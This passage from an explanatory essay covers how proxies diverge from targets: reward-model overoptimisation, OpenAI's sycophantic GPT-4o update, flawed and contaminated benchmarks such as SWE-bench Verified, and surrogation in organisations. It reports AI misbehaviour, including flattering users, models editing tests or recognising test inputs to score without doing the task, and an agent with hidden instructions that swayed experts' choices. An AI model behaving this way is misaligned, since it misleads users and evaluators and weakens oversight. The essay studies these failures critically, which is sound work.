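Here *α* describes the early gain and *β* how quickly it wears off, and both differ between the two methods. The first curve peaks at *d* = *α*/2*β* and the second at *d* = *e*^(*α*/*β* − 1). Suppose *α* is 1 and *β* is 0.2 for best-of-*n* sampling, with gold scores in standard deviations above the original model's average:

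| Answers to choose from | Distance *d* | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

With these invented values, choosing from 16 answers achieves four-fifths of the possible gain, and the developer would have to choose from about 200 billion for the gain to fall back to zero. Best-of-*n* sampling applies only mild optimization pressure because it selects among answers the original model would write. In reinforcement learning, each step starts from the result of the last, so the model can move much further from the original.

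The curves were fitted to the data rather than derived from a theory. The best evidence for the first is that Gao and colleagues chose its form from experiments with up to 1,000 answers, then found that it still fit the results with up to 60,000.

Larger proxies gave higher gold scores, which declined more slowly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of any size did little better than chance. A larger language model started with a higher gold score and gained less, but its score peaked at almost the same distance from the original model. Developers often add a penalty for straying from the original model. In this experiment, the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on the training settings.

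Gao and colleagues attribute the decline in the gold score mostly to extremal effects. For example, if longer answers were better in all the comparisons used to train the proxy, it may score longer answers higher at any length, and optimisation will then produce answers longer than any in those comparisons. Independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy can't explain the decline, since it would only slow the gold score's rise.

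### What the gold model leaves open

The gold model was also a proxy, because it was trained on people's choices. If the language model produced a confident phrase that both reward models scored highly but readers found empty, the experiment would count it as an improvement. Gao and colleagues name this as their main limitation, and mention an earlier case in which a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, learned only to look as if it was grasping a ball. Since the gold and proxy models shared an architecture, they may have shared some mistakes. If real people judged the outputs, the decline could therefore begin earlier than it does on the gold curve.

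Some later tests share this weakness. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers methods that train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. The curve used for reinforcement learning also fit the results for these methods, with half the error of a quadratic curve, but the gold score was how often another language model, GPT-4, preferred the answers.

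A test with known right answers is more convincing. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a model trained for legal reasoning whose proxy reward rose while its accuracy on 320 held-out examples fell by 43 percentage points. After training, 141 of its answers had changed from right to wrong, and only 4 had changed from wrong to right. Its answers also became longer and gained citations and legal jargon, so a client judging by style would have thought they had improved.

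The decline also appears when the reward comes from a rubric, a checklist of what a good answer should contain. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the gold score on a type of medical question not used in training peaked at 31.2% after about 240 steps and then fell, while the proxy score rose to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

A flawed proxy can also produce patterns other than a rise and then a fall in the true reward. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites an analysis in which, depending on the conditions, the true reward may improve throughout, decline from the start, or decline and then recover. An average can also hide the damage. *CriticHack* (2026) reports that, during training in simulation, robots succeeded at their task more often while one particular kind of failure also became more common, which anyone watching only for a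 falling gold score would have missed.

### How much pressure the data can support

If a reward model eventually misleads, a developer would like to know how far to trust it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, relate the safe amount of optimisation to the number of comparisons behind the reward model. They treat training as a choice among answers whose quality follows a bell curve with standard deviation *σ*, and prove that the average gain is at most

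*σ*√(2 × min{*K*, ln(1 + 2*pM*)}),

where *K* is the KL divergence the developer allows, *M* is the number of comparisons and *p* is the share of answers relevant to a given prompt. The second term has a simple origin. *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* answers, and they tell the developer nothing about the rest. The best of many draws from a bell curve gets better only very slowly as the number of draws grows.

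Even with a generous *p* of 1, the limit set by the data is 3.8 standard deviations with 600 comparisons and 5.2 with 300,000, so 500 times as much data raises the limit by little more than a third. Once *K* exceeds roughly ln(*pM*), further optimisation can't raise this limit and may just exploit the proxy's errors.

Aouad and colleagues checked the relationship with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. The peak gold score followed the square root of ln *M* closely (R² = 0.992 for the smallest proxy), but ln *M* itself fitted that proxy almost as well (0.990), and slightly better when the labels contained noise. For the larger proxies with noiseless labels, the square root fitted significantly better. The experiment is strong evidence of diminishing returns to data, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences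 to future work.

Developers can also collect new comparisons on the model's latest answers and retrain the reward model. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same distance into *k* rounds adds *βd* ln *k* to the gold score, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from two to four. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining slows over-optimisation but helps less each time. New comparisons can't correct a mistake that the people making them keep repeating.

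### The flattering version of GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The release finished on 25 April. By 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and the next day it began restoring the earlier version.

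OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mixture of reward signals for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This is a reasonable proxy, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, and OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

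OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. Its automated tests gave good results, but none of them measured flattery. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval and released the update.

The A/B test could hardly have settled the question, because it relied on much the same evidence as the new training signal. A user who asks whether to quit his job tonight may press thumbs-up when the model calls him brave, whether his rating is collected for training or for the A/B test. The testers' unease, although vague, was more informative because their errors had a different source.

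It is unclear how much the thumbs data contributed. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, said that each change had looked beneficial on its own, and reported no experiment that removed one change at a time. Part of the problem may also have been a gap between what the ratings measured and what they were meant to measure, because users who like flattery would reward it in any version of the model. Training then made flattery more common.

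OpenAI's statement *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. It also promises to test for flattery and to let qualitative concerns block a release even when the metrics look good. The last promise seems the most useful, because long-term satisfaction takes time to measure and a test for flattery will catch only the failure that OpenAI already knows about.

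### From a benchmark score to an ability

A benchmark score measures how one model did on one set of tasks under one marking rule, but people usually want to draw a broader conclusion from it. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, argue that a score supports such a conclusion only together with further assumptions, and that stronger conclusions generally need more of them. In their account, validity is a property of the conclusion someone draws, so the same benchmark can be valid for one purpose and not for another.

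| Conclusion from a good score | What must also be true |
|---|---|
| The model would do as well on new tasks of the same kind | It is independent of the test tasks, which are a large enough random sample |
| It would do as well on other tests of the ability | Its performance holds across related datasets and marking rules |
| It has the ability | The tasks, data and marking rule capture the ability |
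| It will be useful in a particular job | The marks reflect the costs and benefits of right and wrong answers there |
| No model could do better | The models tried were diverse, and their data lacked nothing important |

In the ImageNet contest, models sorted photographs into 1,000 classes. The best error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015. When other researchers collected new photographs by the same method, the contest's models did 11% to 14% worse on them. Newer models' scores fell less than older models' scores, which suggests that the drop came from subtle differences in the new photographs rather than from years of fitting models to the old test set.

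The ImageNet contest also allowed five guesses per image, so a model that answered "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" for a picture of a miniature schnauzer got full marks. About a fifth of the images had more than one plausible label, but the contest accepted only one. Of the 1,000 classes, 120 were dog breeds. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet error rates are weak evidence of how often a model would misclassify images in general.

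A good benchmark score doesn't guarantee that a model is useful. GraphCast, a machine-learning model, beat a leading conventional weather forecast on several measures of the benchmark WeatherBench. But when forecasting further ahead, such models tend to average over possible outcomes, which blurs their weather maps. The usual measures also penalise a missed storm too lightly, so an electricity company that has to prepare for storms can't choose a model by its average error.

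### A review of 445 benchmarks

For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. About 78% of the papers defined what the benchmark was meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, such as that of "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Just over half of the papers offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what its designers claimed.

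Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. These checks matter even when a benchmark is valid. If a model solves 80% of 500 problems, the standard error is 1.8 percentage points, so a rival's score of 81% may be higher only by chance.

More than a quarter of the benchmarks relied at least partly on convenience sampling, meaning their designers used whatever questions were easy to get. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that forbids calculators. Exam writers choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model could do well on the exam and still fail with larger numbers. A benchmark can also measure skills it isn't meant to test. About a fifth of the benchmarks required answers in a structured format, and a model that reasons correctly but misplaces a bracket may lose the mark.

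These figures describe designers' habits. They don't show how many benchmarks give wrong results, because a benchmark may measure its target well even if its paper offers no proof. The figures are also approximate, since reviewers who read the same papers agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The review covers research papers up to 2024, so it leaves out the private tests that developers also use.

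### Faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified shows how such problems affect a benchmark that was used across the industry. It consists of 500 real bugs from 12 open-source Python projects. For each one, the model receives a description of the bug and the code from before the fix, and has to write its own fix. The model gets credit only if its fix passes all of the hidden tests.

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove unfair problems from an earlier benchmark, and had three engineers review each of 1,699 candidate problems. In February 2026 it advised developers to stop reporting scores on it. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the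 138.

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct repair didn't need. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so a working repair that used another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things nobody had asked for. In one case, the original programmer had fixed three faults at once, and the tests covered all three although the description mentioned only one.

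The 59.4% applies to problems that o3 found hard, and 82 faulty problems make up 16% of the whole benchmark. A model that failed all of these and solved everything else would score 83.6%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months, so the leading models were already close to the score above which further gains would have to come from faulty problems.

An audit of failures can find correct answers that the tests reject, but not wrong answers that they accept, because those are counted as passes. A repair might pass every test and still break something the tests don't cover, or be so badly written that the project's maintainers would refuse it. To learn how often this happens, someone would have to ask maintainers whether they would accept a sample of passing repairs.

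### Answers the models had already seen

The audit's second finding was contamination, meaning that a model's training data included the test problems or their solutions. OpenAI first noticed it in GPT-5.2, which solved 31 problems that the company thought almost impossible. One problem required a parameter called `edit_only` that its description didn't clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the fact that the project had introduced this parameter in a later version.

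Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the whole industry gained in the previous six months. Some of the answers may have been lucky guesses, but remembered answers could easily account for a gain of that size.

OpenAI then used GPT-5 to test whether three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had memorized any of the problems. Each model could reproduce the original repair or specific wording from the description for some problems. Google's model did so for one problem when given only its identification number. GPT-5 had access to the answers and could have leaked them in its prompts, so OpenAI used another model to check for leaks and reviewed the strongest examples by hand. The test shows that the models had been trained on some of the problems, but it doesn't measure how much this raised their scores. OpenAI competes with Anthropic and Google,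 but it reported the same fault in its own model.

The problems of memorization and faulty tests make each other worse. A programmer who hasn't seen the original repair can't know that the function must be called `get_annotation`, so a test that requires this name unfairly rewards a model for having read the repair.

Training on tasks that merely resemble a benchmark is harder to judge. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that developers increasingly tune their training data to benchmark tasks. A higher score may then reflect real learning or only familiarity with the style of the questions, and it alone can't show that a new model's design is better.

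OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder cases of contamination and no model that could reproduce a complete repair from memory. These findings concern only memorization, and a benchmark that no model has seen before can still have faulty tests. Epoch AI, a research group that runs SWE-bench Verified independently, now labels that older benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

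### How to count a run in which the model cheats

A model may also score well without doing the task. Given control of a computer, it might edit the tests or write code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes a milder case, in which a prompt change raised a score for the quality of a model's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by imitating the expected wording. The model got no better at identifying the defects it was supposed to explain.

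Once evaluators detect cheating, they have to decide how to count it, and the decision can change the result a great deal. Suppose an evaluator wants to know the longest task that a model completes at least half the time, and runs it 100 times at each length:

| Length of task | Honest successes | Runs with cheating | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 80 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 hours | 60 | 20 | 20 |
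| 4 hours | 45 | 25 | 30 |
| 8 hours | 30 | 30 | 40 |
| 16 hours | 10 | 35 | 55 |

If cheating counts as failure, the answer is 2 hours. If the evaluator leaves out the runs where the model cheated, it is 4 hours, because the model succeeded in 45 of the remaining 75 runs at that length. If cheating counts as success, it is 8 hours.

Someone who wants to hand work to the model should count cheating as failure, since a run with doctored tests leaves the work undone. It is harder to measure what the model is capable of, because a run in which it cheated doesn't show whether it could have succeeded honestly, just as a refused loan doesn't show whether the applicant would have repaid. Leaving out these runs assumes the model would have done as well in them as in the others, which is too generous if it cheats mainly when it is stuck. Counting them as failures is too harsh if it cheats to save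 effort. An evaluator could publish all three figures, or close the loophole and run the same tasks again.

These faults need different remedies. Engineers can repair a test that rejects correct code, but the problem remains public and models may have memorised it. Private tasks prevent models from memorising answers, but a model that can reach the test files can still alter them. Preventing that requires a locked test environment and people who read what the model did, and neither fixes an unfair test. OpenAI points to GDPval, for which professionals write the tasks privately and trained reviewers judge the whole result. This addresses several faults at once but takes far more labour than an automatic test.

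### Whether a flawed benchmark still ranks models correctly

Defenders of benchmarks often argue that users mostly want to know which model is better, and that a flawed test may still rank models correctly. The ImageNet results support this, since the models kept their order on the new photographs even though all their scores dropped. In another study, six learning methods that had improved results on ImageNet brought similar gains when researchers trained and tested them on a different image collection. Freiesleben and Zezulka accept ranking models as a sound use of ImageNet, though they reject its error rates.

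As with gaps in child-welfare records, an error that affects all models' scores equally does not change their ranking. Tests that require a function name that can't be guessed cause nearly this kind of error, as long as no model has seen the name before.

Contamination can change how models rank because they are trained on different data. Suppose one model can solve 400 of 500 problems and another can solve 390, but the second has memorized the answers to 20 of the problems it can't solve. The second model then scores 410 and ranks first, although it is worse at programming. ImageNet is weak evidence that rankings are safe from this problem, since the contest gave everyone the same training images, whereas developers of language models choose their own data and often keep it secret.

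The ranking is also least reliable among the best models, which buyers most want to compare. On SWE-bench Verified, weaker models differ in how many ordinary problems they solve. The leaders solve most of those, so the differences between them depend more on the faulty problems, where memory helps. Similarly, König and colleagues report that methods that save money by estimating a model's benchmark score from a small part of the test fail for the strongest models.

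A correct ranking doesn't show how much models differ or whether the best one is good enough. When experts relabelled ImageNet pictures and allowed several labels for each, the ranking held but the gaps between models shrank. A hospital that wants to know whether a model's drug advice is safe needs the model's error rate, because even the top-ranked model may be dangerous.

Developers could test the defence on their own benchmarks by writing new problems of the same kind and comparing how models rank on the old and new sets. They would need relatively few new problems for models whose scores are far apart. To distinguish two models that solve 80% and 82% of problems, they would need about 3,000 if the models' results were independent, and fewer if the models tended to fail on the same problems.

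## How people come to treat the measure as the goal

People can know the difference between a proxy and its target and still lose track of it. Few people would say that days absent from school are the same as need for a tutor, but the head teacher in the first example told the governors that the model finds pupils in need, when it finds pupils who will be absent. The developers of the health-cost score must have known that they had trained it on spending, but its stated purpose was to predict health needs.

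### Answering an easier question

In 2002 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick gave the name "attribute substitution" to a pattern they saw in many earlier experiments on judgement. A person who finds it hard to assess one property of something assesses a related property that comes to mind more easily, then treats the result as an answer to the original question. For example, a patient who wonders whether a surgeon is skilled may actually be judging how confident the surgeon seems.

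According to Kahneman and Frederick, this happens when the property in question is hard to assess, a related one is easy to assess, and the person doesn't check the answer and reject it. One of their main examples is an experiment that Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1973. Participants read a sketch of a graduate student called Tom W., who was intelligent and orderly but had little sympathy for other people. One group ranked nine fields of study by how closely Tom resembled a typical student in each, and another ranked them by how likely he was to be studying each one.

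The two rankings should have differed, because some fields have many more students than others, and a man who seems a perfect fit for a tiny field may still be more likely to be in a large one. But the groups' average rankings had a correlation of 0.97. The second group seems to have answered the first group's question. (Averaging removes differences between people, so individual participants probably followed resemblance less closely than this figure suggests.)

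A score on a screen meets the first two of Kahneman and Frederick's conditions almost by definition. People use a proxy because the target is hard to assess, and the software puts the proxy right in front of them. Whether they check it depends on how busy they are and whether anything reminds them that the proxy differs from the target. A nurse with thirty patients has little time to consider which outcome a risk score of 80 refers to.

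This explains how people read scores better than it explains how they design them. A participant ranks Tom W.'s possible fields of study in a few minutes with nothing at stake, whereas a company may take months to build a model and hold meetings where anyone could point out that spending is not the same as illness.

### Pay and surrogation

Accounting researchers study a slower version of the same error in companies. In *Lost in Translation* (2012), Willie Choi, Gary Hecht and William Tayler examined surrogation, in which a manager loses sight of the strategy behind a measure and acts as though the measure were the strategy. Suppose a chain of shops wants loyal customers and measures loyalty with a satisfaction survey. A manager who hands out free coffee on survey days because she believes that a higher score means more loyal customers, whatever raised it, is surrogating. If she knew the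 coffee did nothing for loyalty and handed it out to get her bonus, she would be gaming the survey instead.

Both managers buy coffee, but if the chain ended the bonus, the first would probably stop, while the second might carry on because she thinks she is doing her job.

Choi, Hecht and Tayler ran experiments in which participants acted as managers. Tying pay to a single measure of a strategic goal increased surrogation, but participants whose pay depended on several measures of the same goal surrogated less. A likely reason is that the measures sometimes move in different directions, and a manager who sees satisfaction go up while repeat purchases go down has to ask what the company wanted. Using several measures could help in this way even if they shared most of their errors, so that few errors cancelled, as long as the measures sometimes diverged.

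*Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (2013), a second paper by the same researchers, found that managers surrogate less when they have taken part in choosing the strategy. A manager who has argued for loyal customers over low prices has had to think about loyalty apart from any measure of it. One who receives the strategy and the survey in the same email may never have thought about them separately.

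Because the researchers decided how each participant earned money, they could show that pay itself made a difference. But a participant sees the company, its strategy and its measures for the first time that day. A real manager knows her customers and may see at once that a score is wrong, but she has also heard about that score every week for years and may have been promoted because of it. It isn't obvious which matters more, so surrogation could be weaker or stronger in real companies than in the experiments.

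### How a team settles on a label

The people who build a model often get the goal from somebody else and then have to find data for it. In *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (2019), Samir Passi and Solon Barocas described their fieldwork with a company's data science team. The team kept changing what it was trying to predict as it learned which data existed and which outcomes a model could predict, according to *Measurement as Bricolage* (Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues, 2025). Passi and Barocas saw this as a negotiation between the business's aims and a task the team could carry out.

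People may come to treat a proxy as the target without anyone deciding to. A college, for example, might want its students to flourish. The analysts can't measure that, so they choose graduation. Graduation takes four years to observe, so they switch to whether students return for a second year. The college wants to act before then, so they switch again, to whether students still log in to the course website in week six. Each change has a good reason, but the analysts still write "students at risk" on the final slide, and the dean who sees it was not at the meetings and may not know that it is based on logins.

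Guerdan and colleagues wanted to know what drives such changes. In late 2023 they interviewed 15 data scientists, eight in education and seven in health care, about projects they had worked on. They also gave each of them an imaginary project with several possible labels. The participants judged a label by five criteria:

| Criterion | What the team asks | Example from the interviews |
|---|---|---|
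| Validity | Does it capture the concept? | Time in an emergency department depends on staffing as well as illness |
| Predictive performance | Can a model predict it well? | One participant required an AUC of at least 0.7 |
| Simplicity | Can we explain and maintain it? | Managers distrusted a model that combined several signs of "engagement" |
| Portability | Will it work elsewhere? | A model for pets used coarse health data to suit different clinics |
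| Resources | What will it cost? | A maths tutoring company didn't want to take up school time with extra tests |

Participants were more willing to compromise on validity than on some of the other criteria, and several had fixed minimum standards for predictive performance. Guerdan and colleagues think this is because performance comes as a single number, while judging validity means weighing several kinds of evidence. This looks like attribute substitution by a whole team, in which people answer an easy question, such as whether the AUC is above 0.7, in place of the harder question of whether the label is good.

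The data scientists rarely used measurement theorists' terms, but they often spotted the validity problems those theorists warn about. This counts against the charge that developers simply turn measurement into prediction and ignore the rest. One data scientist was building a model to find patients with coeliac disease, and it predicted test results accurately. The data scientist then realised that only patients who already looked ill to a doctor had taken the test, whereas the clinic would use the model on everybody. The team found no way round this problem, known as the selective labels problem, and dropped the project.

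### Swapping a label that is hard to predict

Another participant wanted to predict health complications in people with diabetes and began with heart disease as the label. Heart disease proved hard to predict, so the participant switched to kidney function, which was closely related to the biomarkers already in the data. But some of those biomarkers were also closely related to the definition of the kidney outcome, so the model was partly predicting its own inputs. The participant accepted this overlap because the project was only meant to demonstrate a new method, and said it would matter more in a clinic.

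Guerdan and colleagues call this practice swapping. Teams that do it are optimising the label before there is any score to game. A team that tries six labels and keeps the one a model predicts best is selecting for predictability, and a label can be predictable because it overlaps with the inputs. For instance, past spending predicts future spending well, which makes cost an attractive label for anyone with insurance claims data. The final AUC will then look like evidence that the project succeeded, although the team chose the label partly to get a high AUC.

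Teams can also adopt a proxy without knowing why it was first chosen. Participants often copied labels from earlier projects, which Guerdan and colleagues call piggybacking. One participant, working on university admissions, suggested predicting whether students' college grades would average above 3.0 because other teams had done so. In this way, a team can copy a label that an earlier researcher chose to demonstrate a method, and may never learn that the researcher thought it unsuitable for real patients.

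Copying a standard measure can cause problems that nobody foresees. A participant who built an essay-marking tool evaluated it in the usual way, by measuring agreement with human markers and penalising large disagreements most heavily. The resulting model almost never gave the top mark of six, and students who wanted a perfect score submitted 30, 40 or even 60 attempts. The team eventually switched to a measure that gave students some chance of a six.

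A more inventive label can be just as hard to judge. To measure the "academic work ethic" of new college students, one participant predicted their school grades from their admission test scores and counted those whose grades fell below the prediction as having a poor work ethic. While teaching a first-year class, the participant found that these students were more willing than others to copy homework, and the measure also matched who stayed and graduated. This is evidence for the measure, but a student who was ill for a year, went to a school with strict marking or paid for test coaching would also have grades below the prediction. Illness and strict marking are not signs of a poor work ethic, and illness could also make someone leave college.

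Other people in an organisation can push a team towards a worse label. The participant whose model combined several signs of engagement found that engineers and product managers distrusted it when it showed that their new features hadn't helped. They asked what it was really measuring, which was a good question, but they seem to have asked it mainly when they disliked the results. In practice, the participant used a single outcome that these colleagues regarded as "hard data", because it was easier to defend, but acknowledged that the combined model had advantages as a measure.

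### The case for making do

Guerdan and colleagues defend much of this as bricolage, the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss's term for building things out of whatever is at hand. Data scientists usually have to start with data collected for another purpose, so they can't follow the textbook order of defining a concept, designing a measure and then collecting the data. A rule requiring that order would mostly stop projects or be ignored. Working with the data can also reveal things that planning would miss, as it did with the essay marks.

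The best example is a company that wanted to know whether changes to its maths software helped weak readers. It had reading test scores from only a few schools, so the team trained a model to estimate reading ability from how pupils worked through an early lesson. They checked the estimates against the available scores, then used the model for all the other pupils. The participant who described the project admitted that neither the tests nor the model was perfect, but the company was only evaluating its own software, and no pupil would lose a university place over an error.

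This use of a proxy is sensible because it includes a check against a better measure. The diabetes project had no such check, and its new label was no closer to "health complications" in general than the old one. So the defence covers only some ways of making do with limited data.

Participants in several projects gradually lowered their standards of validity to get better predictions or a simpler model. Guerdan and colleagues call this danger standard erosion. One proposed remedy is to make teams commit to a label before training, but that would also prevent useful corrections. Guerdan and colleagues suggest instead that teams set a minimum standard for each criterion at the start and give up if they can't meet all of them. This would help, though the minimum for validity is by far the hardest to specify. A team could do so by agreeing to measure the target directly in a small sample, and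 to abandon the label if its correlation with the target falls below a level set in advance.

Fifteen interviews are enough to find out which habits exist, but not how common they are. If one data scientist in five has a habit, a random sample of 15 will include at least one person who has it about 96% of the time. But only one of the 15 participants abandoned a project over a flawed label, which is compatible with a true share of under 1% or of 30%. The researchers also recruited participants through their own professional contacts, who may think about measurement more than most. In addition, people who describe old projects tend to remember better reasons than they had at the time.

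### Language models that write the analysis

An analyst can now ask a language model to write the code for a risk model, which may leave the selection of what to predict to the language model. Zhang and Coston tested this with 11 language models from OpenAI and Anthropic. They requested models to predict whether a child would be the subject of another report, what a patient's care would cost, and what a jobseeker would earn. In each case, the intended target was the outcome without the relevant intervention (an investigation, a care programme or job training, respectively).

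Code passed if it handled decision dependence (the effect of past interventions on the recorded outcomes) in an accepted way, such as training only on people who had received no help. Zhang and Coston tested six models in August 2026 and five newer ones in September, with seven versions of each prompt. The table shows the pass rates for three of the models.

| What the prompt contained | Models | Child welfare | Health care | Employment |
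|---|---|---|---|---|
| General description of the task | Older | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| | Newer | 23% | 2% | 78% |
| Also how the decision affects outcomes | Older | 51% | 57% | 51% |
| | Newer | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Exact target, assumption and procedure | Older | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| | Newer | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A plain description of the setting was evidently enough for the newer models to write the right code. Without one, their success varied greatly by field. Claude Fable 5.1 passed in all 30 of its employment responses but only 7 of its 30 child-welfare responses. Zhang and Coston suspect this is because the employment data come from a famous study that economists have used for decades to discuss this problem, so the models may have seen the solution in training. If so, the employment figures overstate how well the models would do with an agency's own records.

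Many responses described the problem but did not address it in their code. When given only the general description, the newer models did this in 57% of their responses on child welfare, 40% on health care and 14% on employment. One response included code that trained a model on everyone's earnings, whether or not they had enrolled, and a note that the predictions did not show what people would earn without job training.

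An explanation like that is honest, and about two-thirds of these mismatched responses contained a similar warning. Few responses from the newer models (about 1% with the general description) contained a false claim to have estimated the intended target or a false description of their own code. For the older models, the figure was 8% when the prompt described the setting. So an analyst who reads the whole response will usually learn of the problem, but one who only runs the code and looks at the AUC won't, because the model may predict the recorded outcomes very well.

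When the prompt told the models to train on people who had received no help, nearly all did. But only 2% of correct responses from the older models and 21% from the newer ones named any of the assumptions this requires, such as ignorability. Where ignorability fails, code can pass the test and still underestimate risk.

The lowest scores are less serious than they look. The general prompt didn't state the target, so a model that predicted recorded outcomes was roughly following instructions. In the health data, only about 0.9% of records belong to people in the care programme. If the programme cut their costs by a fifth, ignoring it would change the average by about 0.2%, although the error would be larger for the kinds of patients who often enrol. Ignoring the effect of investigations matters much more in child welfare, where they are common and may change outcomes a lot.

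Zhang and Coston used synthetic records for child welfare and health care, and did not run the code. They used another language model to mark most responses. In the main sample for the newer models, its marks for the code agreed with a human's in 104 of the 105 cases they checked. They tested only for decision dependence, and code that passed in the health task still predicted cost rather than illness.

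### Experts who followed a coin flip

Whether such mistakes reach a final report depends on the analysts who use the language models. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (2026), Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested how far experts defer to an AI agent when there is no right answer. Fifty people with experience in causal analysis used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative and recommend whether to expand or end the programme.

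They made four decisions, each with two defensible options. One was whether to measure outcomes by crop yield per hectare or by yield per operating cost (Turner, *AI advice and expert judgment*, 2026). The others were which comparison method to use, which farms to include and how to weight them. For each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. Hidden instructions told it to argue honestly for that option. *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (KIberblick, 2026) reports that the instructions also told it to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

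The choice of measure could easily decide the recommendation. If the advice raises yield per hectare by 6% but raises operating costs per hectare by 5%, yield per operating cost rises by about 1%. With a threshold of 3% for expanding the programme, an analyst using yield per hectare would expand it and one using yield per operating cost would end it. Both measures are proxies for the farmers' welfare, and choosing between them means deciding whether the cooperative is short of land or of money.

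Across the four decisions, participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time. By chance alone, they would have chosen it half the time. If 72% of choices followed the agent and the other 28% were independent of it, half of that 28% would still match its option, for a total of 86%. The agent's preference therefore changed the probability of choosing an option by 72 percentage points. Agreement was highest for the outcome measure, at 92%, according to Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*.

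Some participants stated a preference before hearing the agent's argument. They switched 60% of the time when the agent argued for the other option, compared with 6% when it agreed with them. So the result was not limited to people who had no opinion.

Fifty people are plenty for a result this large. Even if each participant's four decisions counted as only one, the margin of error would be about ten points either way, and the result would still be far from the 50% expected by chance. The evidence for an effect on the final recommendation is weaker. When the agent favoured expansion, 54% of participants recommended it, compared with 36% otherwise. Herdağdelen and colleagues' main estimate of this effect was 17 points, with a p-value of 0.069, and TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* notes that this came from a one-tailed test, which is more lenient than a two-tailed one. A study would need about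 230 participants to have a good chance of detecting a gap of that size.

The agent may still have influenced the recommendation indirectly, because participants based it on estimates that depended on the four earlier decisions. In an exploratory analysis, the coin flips alone predicted 82% of recommendations, while always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time.

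Herdağdelen and colleagues also asked participants to justify their choices. In response, 77% repeated the agent's arguments at least once, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. This is weaker evidence of unawareness than it seems, because people justifying a method naturally give reasons for it and wouldn't normally add that a colleague suggested it. The participants also remembered most of their decisions accurately. More worryingly, just over half of those who answered the final questionnaire rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's, although by Obozrevatel's account the agent had influenced them about as much as it had the others.

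Following the agent was not a mistake in this experiment, because both options were reasonable and the agent argued well. It is a problem if a client pays for an expert's judgement about what to measure and gets a random choice instead. The researchers made the agent's preferences stronger than usual to measure their effect, so its influence may be smaller in everyday use. They also registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had begun, which gives somewhat less protection against choosing the analysis to suit the results.

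The study can't show that experts would do better without an agent. Eleven others chose to work without one. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports that they took a median of 90 minutes, compared with 65 for the 50 who used an agent, and that six of the 11 made serious errors of method, compared with three of the 50. But the 11 chose their own group and were less experienced on average, so the agent may not explain the difference.

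Deferring to an AI system can be plainly harmful when a question has a right answer. TecnoAndroid describes five experiments by Chiara Marcoccia, Valerio Capraro and Walter Quattrociocchi, in which 3,132 participants answered hard questions and could always say that they didn't know. Those who saw AI suggestions, which were deliberately wrong, said "I don't know" much less often. Their accuracy fell to about a third of what it was without AI, and their confidence nearly doubled. Paying for right answers and penalising wrong ones made little difference. An agent that is always wrong is as artificial as one that flips coins, but these participants could easily have avoided the error by saying they didn't know, and they mostly didn't do so.

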